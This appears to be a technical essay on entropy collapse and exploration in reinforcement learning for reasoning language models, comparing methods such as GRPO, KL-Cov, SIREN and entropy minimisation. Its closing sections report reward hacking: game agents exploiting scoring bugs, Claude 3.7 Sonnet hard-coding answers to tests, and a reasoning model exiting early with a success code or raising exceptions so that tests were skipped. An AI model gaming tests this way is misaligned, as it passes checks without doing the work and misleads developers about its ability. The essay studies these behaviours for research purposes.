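Like AlphaStar, language models begin reinforcement learning with a competent policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train them on problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. Without intervention, the policy's entropy usually falls close to zero early in training. The classical entropy bonus has not reliably prevented this fall, part of which is useful.

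Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it does not need a separate network to predict values, but it does not identify which tokens made the answer right. The update then uses PPO's clipped ratio.

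### Most of the fall comes early

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training produced only 7% of the gain in score.

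A single run can collapse faster still. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve links a model's entropy H to its validation score R:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When the entropy reaches zero, the score reaches b − a, the highest value the curve allows. Under this formula, a model whose entropy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 nats per token has made 92% of the improvement it could make by reaching zero entropy.

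When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, a widely used open family, the curve predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on coding. Three ways of estimating advantages gave the same curve.

But a good fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau. A model also becomes more certain when it is learning successfully, and any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will trace a smooth curve. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, because studies with other models or off-policy data found different patterns. The curve's ceiling applies only to training without intervention, and some of Cui and colleagues' interventions raised the final score.

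### Why successful training lowers entropy

The direction of the fall follows from how a softmax policy changes. Suppose an update changes the logit of each action a by Δ(a). To a first approximation, the entropy changes by

ΔH ≈ −Σ_a π(a) · (log π(a) − m) · Δ(a)

where m is the policy's average log-probability. The sum is the covariance between an action's log-probability and the change in its logit. If the update favours actions that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If it favours unlikely ones, entropy rises.

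Under plain policy gradient, Δ(a) is the learning rate times π(a) · A(a), where A(a) is the advantage. Under natural policy gradient, it is the learning rate times A(a). In both cases, entropy tends to fall when the likely actions are also the better ones.

Suppose a model can continue a solution with one of two words and chooses the first 90% of the time. Its entropy at that point is 0.325 nats. If the first word leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, a natural policy gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the first word's probability to 91.7% and lowers the entropy to 0.287 nats. If the success rates are swapped, the same step lowers the first word's probability to 88.1% and raises the entropy to 0.366 nats.

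A pretrained model's most probable continuations are usually better than its rare ones, at least on problems it can already partly solve. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B. It was large at first, when entropy was falling fastest, and then shrank but stayed positive. It was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model's most probable tokens led to the right answer less reliably.

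The derivation assumes a separate logit for every action in every state, while a neural network shares its parameters among all of them. The measured changes still followed the predicted pattern closely. This suggests that much of the early fall in entropy comes from reinforcing choices the model already preferred and that were mostly right, rather than from an accident of the algorithm.

### Why an entropy bonus can fill an answer with nonsense

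A Qwen2.5 model chooses from about 150,000 tokens at every step, and nearly all of them are wrong. The classical entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over all of them.

Suppose the bonus moves just 0.1% of the probability at each position onto random tokens. The chance that a 4,000-token answer contains none of them is

0.999^4000 ≈ 2%

A leak of 0.01% per token would still spoil about a third of the answers.

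Leaking probability also increases the entropy bonus efficiently. Spreading 0.1% evenly over 150,000 tokens adds about 0.02 nats at each position. Suppose one position in 50 offers a real choice between two words, split 90/10. Making every such choice 50/50 would raise the average entropy by only 0.007 nats per token, so the useless leak increases the bonus nearly three times as much as this useful change.

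The exp(r/τ) rule gives a rough estimate of how much a wrong token must lower the expected return to stay rare. To keep the combined probability of 150,000 wrong tokens below 0.1%, each must lower the expected return by at least 18.8τ, compared with 9.7τ for the 17 wrong actions on an Atari joystick. At τ = 0.005, a wrong token would have to reduce the chance of a right answer by about 9 percentage points. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the real threshold will differ. Each wrong token also lowers the return less as wrong tokens become more common, because one more does little extra harm to an answer that already contains several.

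In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus of 0.005, and the entropy exploded at step 40. In the example they examined, the distribution over the first token had become nearly uniform, and the rest of the answer was largely meaningless, with high entropy at almost every position. Before training, only a small share of tokens had high entropy, and these were often words that steer the argument, such as "Once" and "Then". *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports the same pattern for words such as "because" and "however".

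Jiang and colleagues suggest that long answers make the problem worse, because an odd token makes the next one harder to predict, which leads to more odd tokens. The problem is milder for simulated walking robots, which have three to six continuous controls and at most about a thousand steps per episode.

### A narrow range between collapse and explosion

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, also tested a range of entropy weights on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Comparing the three studies shows how unpredictable the useful range is:

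| Entropy weight τ | Cui and colleagues | He and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Little effect | Entropy still collapsed | Not reported |
| 0.0005 | Not reported | Exploded | Not reported |
| 0.001 | Little effect | Exploded | Little effect on entropy |
| 0.005 | Stable entropy, no better score | Exploded | Exploded |
| 0.01 | Exploded | Exploded | Not reported |

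A weight of 0.001 was therefore too weak in two studies and too strong in the third. In the tests by He and colleagues, one weight failed to stop the collapse, and a weight five times as large eventually ruined the model.

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the training data. He et al. ran the same configuration, with a bonus weight of 0.001, on two sets of maths problems. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other. In another pair of early runs, a weight of 0.005 slowed the collapse in entropy and improved test scores compared with 0.001. A fixed bonus can therefore help, but a weight that works in one run may ruin another.

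The choice of prompts can also shift the balance between the entropy bonus and the reward. If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, only the entropy bonus acts on them. He et al. drop such groups from each batch so that the bonus does not gain influence relative to the reward.

A KL penalty towards the original model avoids the leak, because that model gives nonsense almost no probability. But Cui and colleagues found that the penalty lowered the score, even though it kept entropy stable. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained a model for one stage with a penalty weight of 0.001, then continued with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy moved back towards the original model and its score hardly improved.

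The Minecraft agent, by contrast, benefited from a KL penalty because it had to keep skills for later in the game. A maths model receives a reward for every complete answer, so training rewards the skills it needs from the start, and the penalty mainly limits how far it can improve. He and colleagues held their penalty's weight constant, whereas the Minecraft penalty weakened over training.

### Training on fresh answers

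The number of gradient steps taken on each batch of answers has a large effect on entropy. He et al. compared one, two and four steps per batch, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. With one step, entropy declined gradually and the score kept improving. With two or four, entropy fell to very low values within a few training steps, and the score stopped improving consistently.

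Splitting a batch into several updates bases each update on fewer answers, which makes it noisier, and also makes the updates slightly off-policy. Either effect could have caused the entropy collapse. To separate them, He and colleagues trained on equally small batches of fresh answers. Entropy did not collapse, and these runs eventually scored higher than the ones that made several updates per batch. Quadrupling the batch size while still taking four steps did not help. They conclude that the main problem is learning from answers written by an earlier version of the policy.

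Extra updates are tempting because they add little training time. For the largest Skywork model, generating answers took 72% of the training time and updating the parameters took only 9%. In the smaller experiments, 1,000 training steps took 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 hours with four. Some systems also generate answers with an older copy of the model, so fresh answers aren't always available.

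The sampling temperature is a separate setting from the entropy weight τ. It divides the logits while the model writes its answers, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At 0.6, a 90/10 choice becomes about 97.5/2.5. He and colleagues found that models trained with a temperature of 0.6 started at very low entropy or reached it within about 100 steps, and learned more slowly than models trained at 1.0. Generating more answers per prompt had little effect on entropy but improved the final score.

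### Letting rare tokens rise faster

DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, raises PPO's upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit unchanged, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. A token that starts at a probability of 1% can then reach 50% in about 16 rounds instead of 22.

This change has an effect only when training updates the model several times on the same batch, since every ratio is 1 at the first update. The tokens it lets back into the update are mostly unlikely ones in successful answers. Making them more probable raises entropy, according to the covariance rule.

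The best upper limit varies between set-ups. In the run by He and colleagues with four updates per batch, limits of 1.25 and 1.265 slowed the collapse in entropy and improved the score, but at 1.28 entropy rose sharply and the score did not improve. Jiang and colleagues used 1.28 in all their main runs, and entropy still fell early in training when they added no bonus. Cui and colleagues found that a limit of 1.28 helped at first, but training became unstable and the score later declined.

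### Restraining a few tokens

Cui and colleagues tried to control the covariance directly. For each token they calculate

(log π(token) − batch average) · (A − batch average)

At the start of training, the values averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%, so a tiny fraction of tokens accounts for much of the pressure on entropy.

Their first method, Clip-Cov, randomly picks 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with covariance between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. The second, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the probabilities of the 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

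| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, upper limit 1.28 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

On the larger model, KL-Cov raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 21.8 to 36.8. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher.

The covariance formula suggests that these methods mostly keep training from suppressing rare tokens in failed answers too quickly, although they are usually described as stopping likely, successful tokens from becoming even more likely. A log-probability can't be above zero, so if the batch average is −0.5, even a token with a probability of 100% is only 0.5 above it. That token needs an advantage above 2 to reach a covariance of 1, which happens in a group of eight only when a single answer is right. A token with a probability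 of 1% in a wrong answer reaches 2.4 with an advantage of only −0.58. Most tokens with very high covariance should therefore be rare tokens in failed answers.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Cov averaged 43.0 and KL-Cov 44.5, compared with 44.2 for the same training without either. They used a different model, different data and a higher clip limit, any of which could explain why the gains disappeared.

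Verma had more success with Clip-Cov on the search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third, and raising the upper clip limit in the fourth was not enough. The fifth version used Clip-Cov, and entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

Jiang and colleagues kept the entropy bonus but changed what it rewards. Their method, SIREN, has three parts:

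1. At each position, it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total probability, and calculates entropy among those.
2. It applies the entropy term only at the positions where that entropy is highest.
3. It penalises the squared difference between the resulting average and its value at the start of training, instead of always pushing entropy upwards.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 9%, and the other 150,000 share the last 1%. If the cut-off is 95%, the method keeps the first three. The highest possible entropy is then log 3, or 1.10 nats, instead of 11.9, and there is no gain from moving probability to the other tokens.

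Jiang and colleagues built SIREN on Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and compared it with other methods on five maths benchmarks. The table gives the average score of single answers and the score when the model submits its most common answer out of 8 or 32.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.3 | 39.9 |
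| Dr. GRPO | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| With ordinary bonus, τ = 0.001 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| With KL-Cov | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| With SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |

SIREN improves single answers modestly, and most of its gain is in the vote. This is plausible if training has kept several independent routes to the right answer, because errors from different routes are less likely to agree. The vote improved by 2.4 points on a smaller Qwen model and by 2.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

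The third part of SIREN, which gives entropy a level to return to, is the most important. Without it, entropy exploded even at a weight of 0.0001, and the average score was 30.6. With the third part alone, the average score was 43.6, slightly worse than Dr. GRPO, but the majority-vote score reached 52.3. Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens doesn't set a level for entropy, so a model can still become too random among those tokens.

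*Reasoning with Exploration* adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage but does not let the gradient flow through that term. The model therefore learns more from tokens chosen at uncertain points, without being directly rewarded for becoming more uncertain. The paper reports longer and deeper reasoning, but in Jiang and colleagues' comparison the method averaged 43.5, slightly below Dr. GRPO.

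### Holding entropy at a target

He and colleagues adjust the bonus during training, much as soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature. They set a target of 0.2 nats per token and start the bonus's weight at zero. The weight rises by 0.005 whenever entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount whenever entropy is above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target.

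That cut-off matters because a single adjustment brings the weight to a level that made entropy explode when the weight was held constant. The controller can use a weight this large because it stops applying it as soon as entropy recovers.

In the run with four updates per batch, the controller prevented the collapse and raised the test score, but entropy remained unstable. Because the bonus covered the whole vocabulary, He and colleagues suspect it was still raising the probability of unintended tokens. They recommend the controller only with one or two updates per batch. Combining a target with SIREN's restriction to plausible tokens would address the problem of unintended tokens, and SIREN's third part is already a kind of target.

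The controller's benefit is less clear when the model trains only on fresh answers. The experimental run with one update per batch and no entropy control scored 69.2% and 53.3% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The released 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, which used the controller, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6%. The two runs differed in other ways, but their nearly identical averages suggest that avoiding stale data removed much of the need for an entropy bonus.

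### Lowering entropy on purpose

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to be more certain improved its performance on several tasks, which suggests that low entropy is not harmful in itself. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 35,000 maths problems without answers and rewarded it only for low entropy.

| Average score on five maths benchmarks | Uses correct answers in the reward? | Score |
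|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 |
| RLOO, a similar method | Yes | 43.9 |
| Reward for low entropy at each token | No | 42.9 |

On coding, the same reward raised a model's average from 22.3 to 27.0, compared with 25.4 for GRPO. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop all the reinforcement learning runs early, so correct answers may have influenced when training ended, even though the reward contained no information about which answers were right.

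A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises the right answer to 57%, and repeating the process takes it towards 100%. But if one of the wrong answers starts at 40% and the right one at 20%, the same procedure lowers the right answer to 14% and eventually to almost zero.

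Minimising entropy therefore helps when the model's most likely answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. It cannot find a solution to which the model assigns low probability. Training with verifiable rewards can in principle, provided the model occasionally samples that solution.

The method's limits fit this explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average over the same five benchmarks rose only from 19.6 to about 20, while RLOO with correct answers reached 25.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this model started with weaker reasoning skills, which made its confidence less reliable. On a task that involves predicting an individual's values, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% afterwards.

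Some of the benefit of lower entropy is available without training. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the model's logits during generation to lower the entropy at uncertain positions. On the main problems of SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 4.6% to 10.7%. Because its parameters hadn't changed, the model must already have had the skills needed for the extra solutions.

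Other studies report similar gains. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* lowers entropy across the meanings of answers rather than across individual tokens. Without labelled answers, it raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on maths benchmarks. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports substantial gains from about ten gradient steps on a single unlabelled example. Its researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that excluded the test problems, so memorised answers can't explain the result. Ten steps on one example can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably changes how the model uses what it already knows.

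A model can also make large gains on these benchmarks by learning to present its answers in the expected way. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements in several model families, but notes that before training, the Qwen maths models often fail to follow instructions and score near zero. Some of their improvement may therefore come from better presentation.

In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang discusses an experiment in which training only to raise entropy also improved a model, lifting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such training eventually collapses, while training to lower entropy converges. Still, if a model's score can rise whether entropy rises or falls, a higher score alone doesn't show that the direction caused the improvement.

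### When low entropy is a warning

Entropy minimization and the early phase of GRPO both strengthen choices that are already probable, which works as long as those choices are better than the alternatives. A positive covariance between probability and advantage means that the more probable choices tend to be the better ones. The sharp fall in entropy in the first few hundred steps can therefore be a sign of efficient learning, even though it also reduces the variety of later answers.

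As training continues, a model's confidence may become a less reliable sign that its answer is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were more poorly calibrated. If a model becomes equally certain of its right and wrong answers, becoming more certain no longer helps it choose between them.

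Low entropy alone cannot show that a run converged prematurely, but a better result from another run can, as in two of the comparisons above. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 45.8 under GRPO but reached 52.2 with KL-Cov, and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork runs that reused their data stopped at lower scores than the run that did not.

More entropy doesn't reliably mean a better policy. Cui and colleagues could set entropy at different levels by varying the strength of their interventions, but they saw no relationship between the level and the score. They leave open whether there is a best value. A target such as 0.2 nats may keep one model learning but be too high or too low for another, so researchers have to choose it by comparing test scores, as with any other setting.

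## Language models and unlikely strategies: what training finds and what it misses

Most of the methods in the last section change how often a model gives answers it already sometimes gives. Training would be more valuable, and harder to control, if it also found strategies that the starting model almost never uses. For that to happen, the strategy must score higher on the training objective than the alternatives, and the model must try it often enough to learn from it.

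### A chance of one in a million

Suppose a language model uses some strategy once in a million answers, and the strategy earns a reward of 1 more than the usual one. Training includes a KL penalty towards the starting model, with weight β. By the exp(r/β) rule, the optimal policy multiplies the strategy's odds by e^(1/β). At β = 0.05 that is a factor of 485 million, so the optimal policy uses the strategy more than 99% of the time. At β = 0.1 the factor is 22,000, and the optimal policy uses the strategy about 2% of the time.

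*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Overcoming a prior of one in a million takes 13.8 nats of evidence, the natural logarithm of a million. A reward of 1 supplies 1/β nats, which is 20 at β = 0.05 and 10 at β = 0.1. The reward therefore outweighs the prior only when β is below about 0.072.

This matters only after the model tries the strategy. If the policy stays close to where it started, 100,000 answers have only about a 10% chance of including the strategy at least once, while ten million almost certainly include it.

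| Strategy's starting probability | Optimum prefers it when β is below | Chance of appearing in 2,048 answers | In 100,000 | In 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.145 | 87% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.072 | 0.2% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.048 | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 1% |

Lowering a strategy's probability from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the threshold for β by only a third, but it multiplies the number of answers needed to sample the strategy by a thousand. Language-model training often uses a KL weight of 0.001 or none at all, which is far below every threshold in the table, so the usual obstacle to learning a very rare strategy is sampling it at all.

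Training is much more likely to come across a rare trick that works on every problem than an equally rare solution to one problem. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 1,000 updates with 2,048 answers per update, or about two million answers. A one-in-a-million trick that works on every problem, such as a way to fool the checker, would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once. If a run of this size cycled through 2,000 problems, each would receive about 1,000 answers, so a one-in-a-million solution to a particular problem would have a 0.1% chance of appearing.

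This calculation treats the strategy as a single choice. Suppose instead that the strategy requires ten unusual choices in a row, each of which the model makes 25% of the time. The combined probability is again about one in a million. If the reward gives some credit for each correct choice, the model gets feedback on every choice from the start and can learn them separately.

Practice on other problems can make the strategy more likely even without partial credit. If it raises the probability of each of the ten choices from 25% to 50%, the probability of the whole strategy rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand before the model has ever completed it. Training can also make the strategy less likely. If each choice looks like a mistake without the other nine, and training cuts the probability of each from 25% to 10%, the whole strategy becomes about 10,000 times rarer.

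### When several answers are equally good

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives equally rewarded answers the same relative probabilities as the starting model did. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that automatic checkers usually give every right answer the same reward, so the objective never favours the rarer ones, whatever the penalty's weight β.

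A small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, an extra reward of 0.1 makes an answer more than 10^43 times as likely as an alternative that started out equally probable. Mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few of many good answers, can therefore be the correct solution to the problem the designers set.

Experiments suggest that sampling makes the collapse worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but the optimum would have kept the starting model's mixture of the two. The optimum also can't explain why any run would settle on 2. A feedback loop in which likely answers grow more likely faster fits these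 results better. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this loop, and needs careful tuning to keep it in check.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving rarer good answers a higher reward. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times rarer the answer is than the most likely good answer in the batch, as measured under the starting model. At β = 0.01, an answer that is 1,000 times rarer gets a bonus of 0.069, which makes both answers equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs gave 1s and 2s about equally often. But the bonus applies only to answers the model has sampled, so it preserves alternatives the model already produces and does not find new ones.

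### Solving more problems, or the same ones more often

Researchers often test for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

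In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given more, often within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

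Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' results. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. The coding results showed the same pattern, and they are stronger evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

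Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, link the lost coverage to entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* partly supports this. Higher entropy went with higher pass@64 on all five of its maths benchmarks, but not on coding or instruction following. Low entropy can't be the whole cause, though. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its coverage improved only slightly and stayed below that of the starting model.

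Another explanation, from Zhou, is that a rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. Such a group provides no reward signal, while updates from other problems keep changing the parameters that all the problems share.

On a test set of olympiad problems, Zhou's training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou attributes the lost coverage to problems that the starting model rarely solved. That fits the explanation, but the paper's counts conflict. One table gives an average of 654 lost problems of this kind, while another gives 201 lost problems of all kinds.

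Zhou then tried protecting the problems at risk by ignoring the reward and applying only a KL penalty when none of eight answers from the starting model was right. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. In single runs with other remedies, an entropy bonus raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.8% but lowered pass@1 from 25.0% to 22.9%. A KL penalty on every problem had similar but smaller effects. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that a much weaker KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

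### Longer runs, larger groups and partial credit

The first reply to Yue and colleagues was that they had not trained their models for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. It combined a KL penalty with a higher upper clip limit, and periodically replaced the reference policy with a more recent one. Its developers reported that the trained model could solve puzzles that the starting model could not.

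*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at most problems. The second version solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388. The first version still outperformed the starting model on a few puzzle types, including colouring a graph of 20 points. On another graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate for one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the trained and starting models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

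Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a test of 8,192 attempts. If two identical models took this test, almost half the time one would solve the problem and the other wouldn't. But chance should produce gains and losses equally often, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

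Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models chose tokens more randomly while their final answers became less varied. A model can vary its wording, or its route to an answer, without producing a wider range of answers, so average entropy per token can rise while the model explores fewer outcomes.

Several of the same researchers argue in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) that ProRL plateaued because it sampled too few answers per problem. They took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number from 16 to 512. Its scores began to rise again, while further training with 16 answers lowered them.

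BroRL's analysis of a single update helps explain the result. Correct answers in the sample gain probability, but correct answers outside it can lose some, and this risk shrinks as the sample grows. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The larger group still has only a 0.05% chance of including a one-in-a-million answer. BroRL is good evidence that some plateaus come from too little sampling, but higher scores alone don't show that the trained model can solve problems the starting model never could.

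Partial credit has produced a clearer case of a new skill. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created programming puzzles in an invented language that the model could not have seen in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle of one type, with 128 attempts at each. It made no progress when rewarded only for passing every test. Rewarding it for the share of tests passed helped at first, but fewer than one in 10,000 of its programs were fully correct.

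Sun and colleagues combined the two rewards, switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a warm-up on partial credit. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then quickly improved to nearly 100%. It wrote 768 programs per step, or about 350,000 before it improved.

The starting model's true success rate may not have been zero, since failing all 128 attempts on each of 100 test puzzles is compatible with a rate of around one in 4,000. The experiment still shows that training can make an ability reliable even when it is initially too rare to appear in an ordinary test. The comparison with the all-or-nothing reward shows that partial credit caused the improvement.

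The missing ideas can also come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, increased coverage at every k they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher only on problems near or beyond the limit of the model's ability, then applies reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied the new behaviour and reinforcement learning made it reliable, which raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families.

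### What the new mathematics adds

In 2026, AI systems began to find mathematical constructions that human experts had not found. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in May in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* in July that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the AI had invented a completely new construction.

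These results show that the limits of small models from 2025 are not limits on AI in general. But they don't show how much exploration during reinforcement learning contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same model before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts. The newer systems also differ from the earlier ones in their size, their pretraining and the amount of computation they use to answer. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's September article *Why would you ruin your career?*. Some of the exploration may therefore happen after training, while the model works on the problem.

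A new result can consist entirely of familiar kinds of steps. Suppose a construction takes 50 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole construction about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts. It would then find a result nobody had seen before, although training had only made familiar steps more reliable.

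### Exploits that began with random play

The same question applies to unwanted strategies. Reward hacking, or reward gaming, means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Agents without pretraining have done this too.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

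The agent could build up this exploit in small steps, with a reward for each, so it did not need to make a very unlikely discovery. Random steering sometimes hits a target, and each further hit earns more points. The half-cheetah learned to move on its back in much the same way.

The exploit in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid, was less obvious. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents with an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of a neural network, changes each copy's parameters at random, lets each play the game and combines the best ones. One agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in a seemingly random way. The game stayed on that level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent received close to a million points.

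The agent learned from scratch, so it could not have got this idea from human play. The search method may have helped, because changing a network's parameters alters its behaviour throughout a game and can produce a consistent odd habit that independent random actions rarely would. The bug was still hard to trigger, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games.

### Reward gaming in language models

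*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes reward hacking as a pervasive failure mode. Developers have documented several cases while training their own models. In each case, it matters whether the model discovered the trick or had already learned it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports that the model sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed the habit to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Public code contains many programs with hard-coded answers, so the model had almost certainly picked up this idea in pretraining, and reinforcement learning only had to make it more common.

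OpenAI's case involved more specific tricks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe a model that had to write code to pass a set of tests. It learned to end the program with a code that signals success before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the testing software skip tests. Both commands are ordinary features of Python, so the model had already learned them in pretraining, but it could not have learned there that they would work in this particular training environment. It still had to discover that during training.

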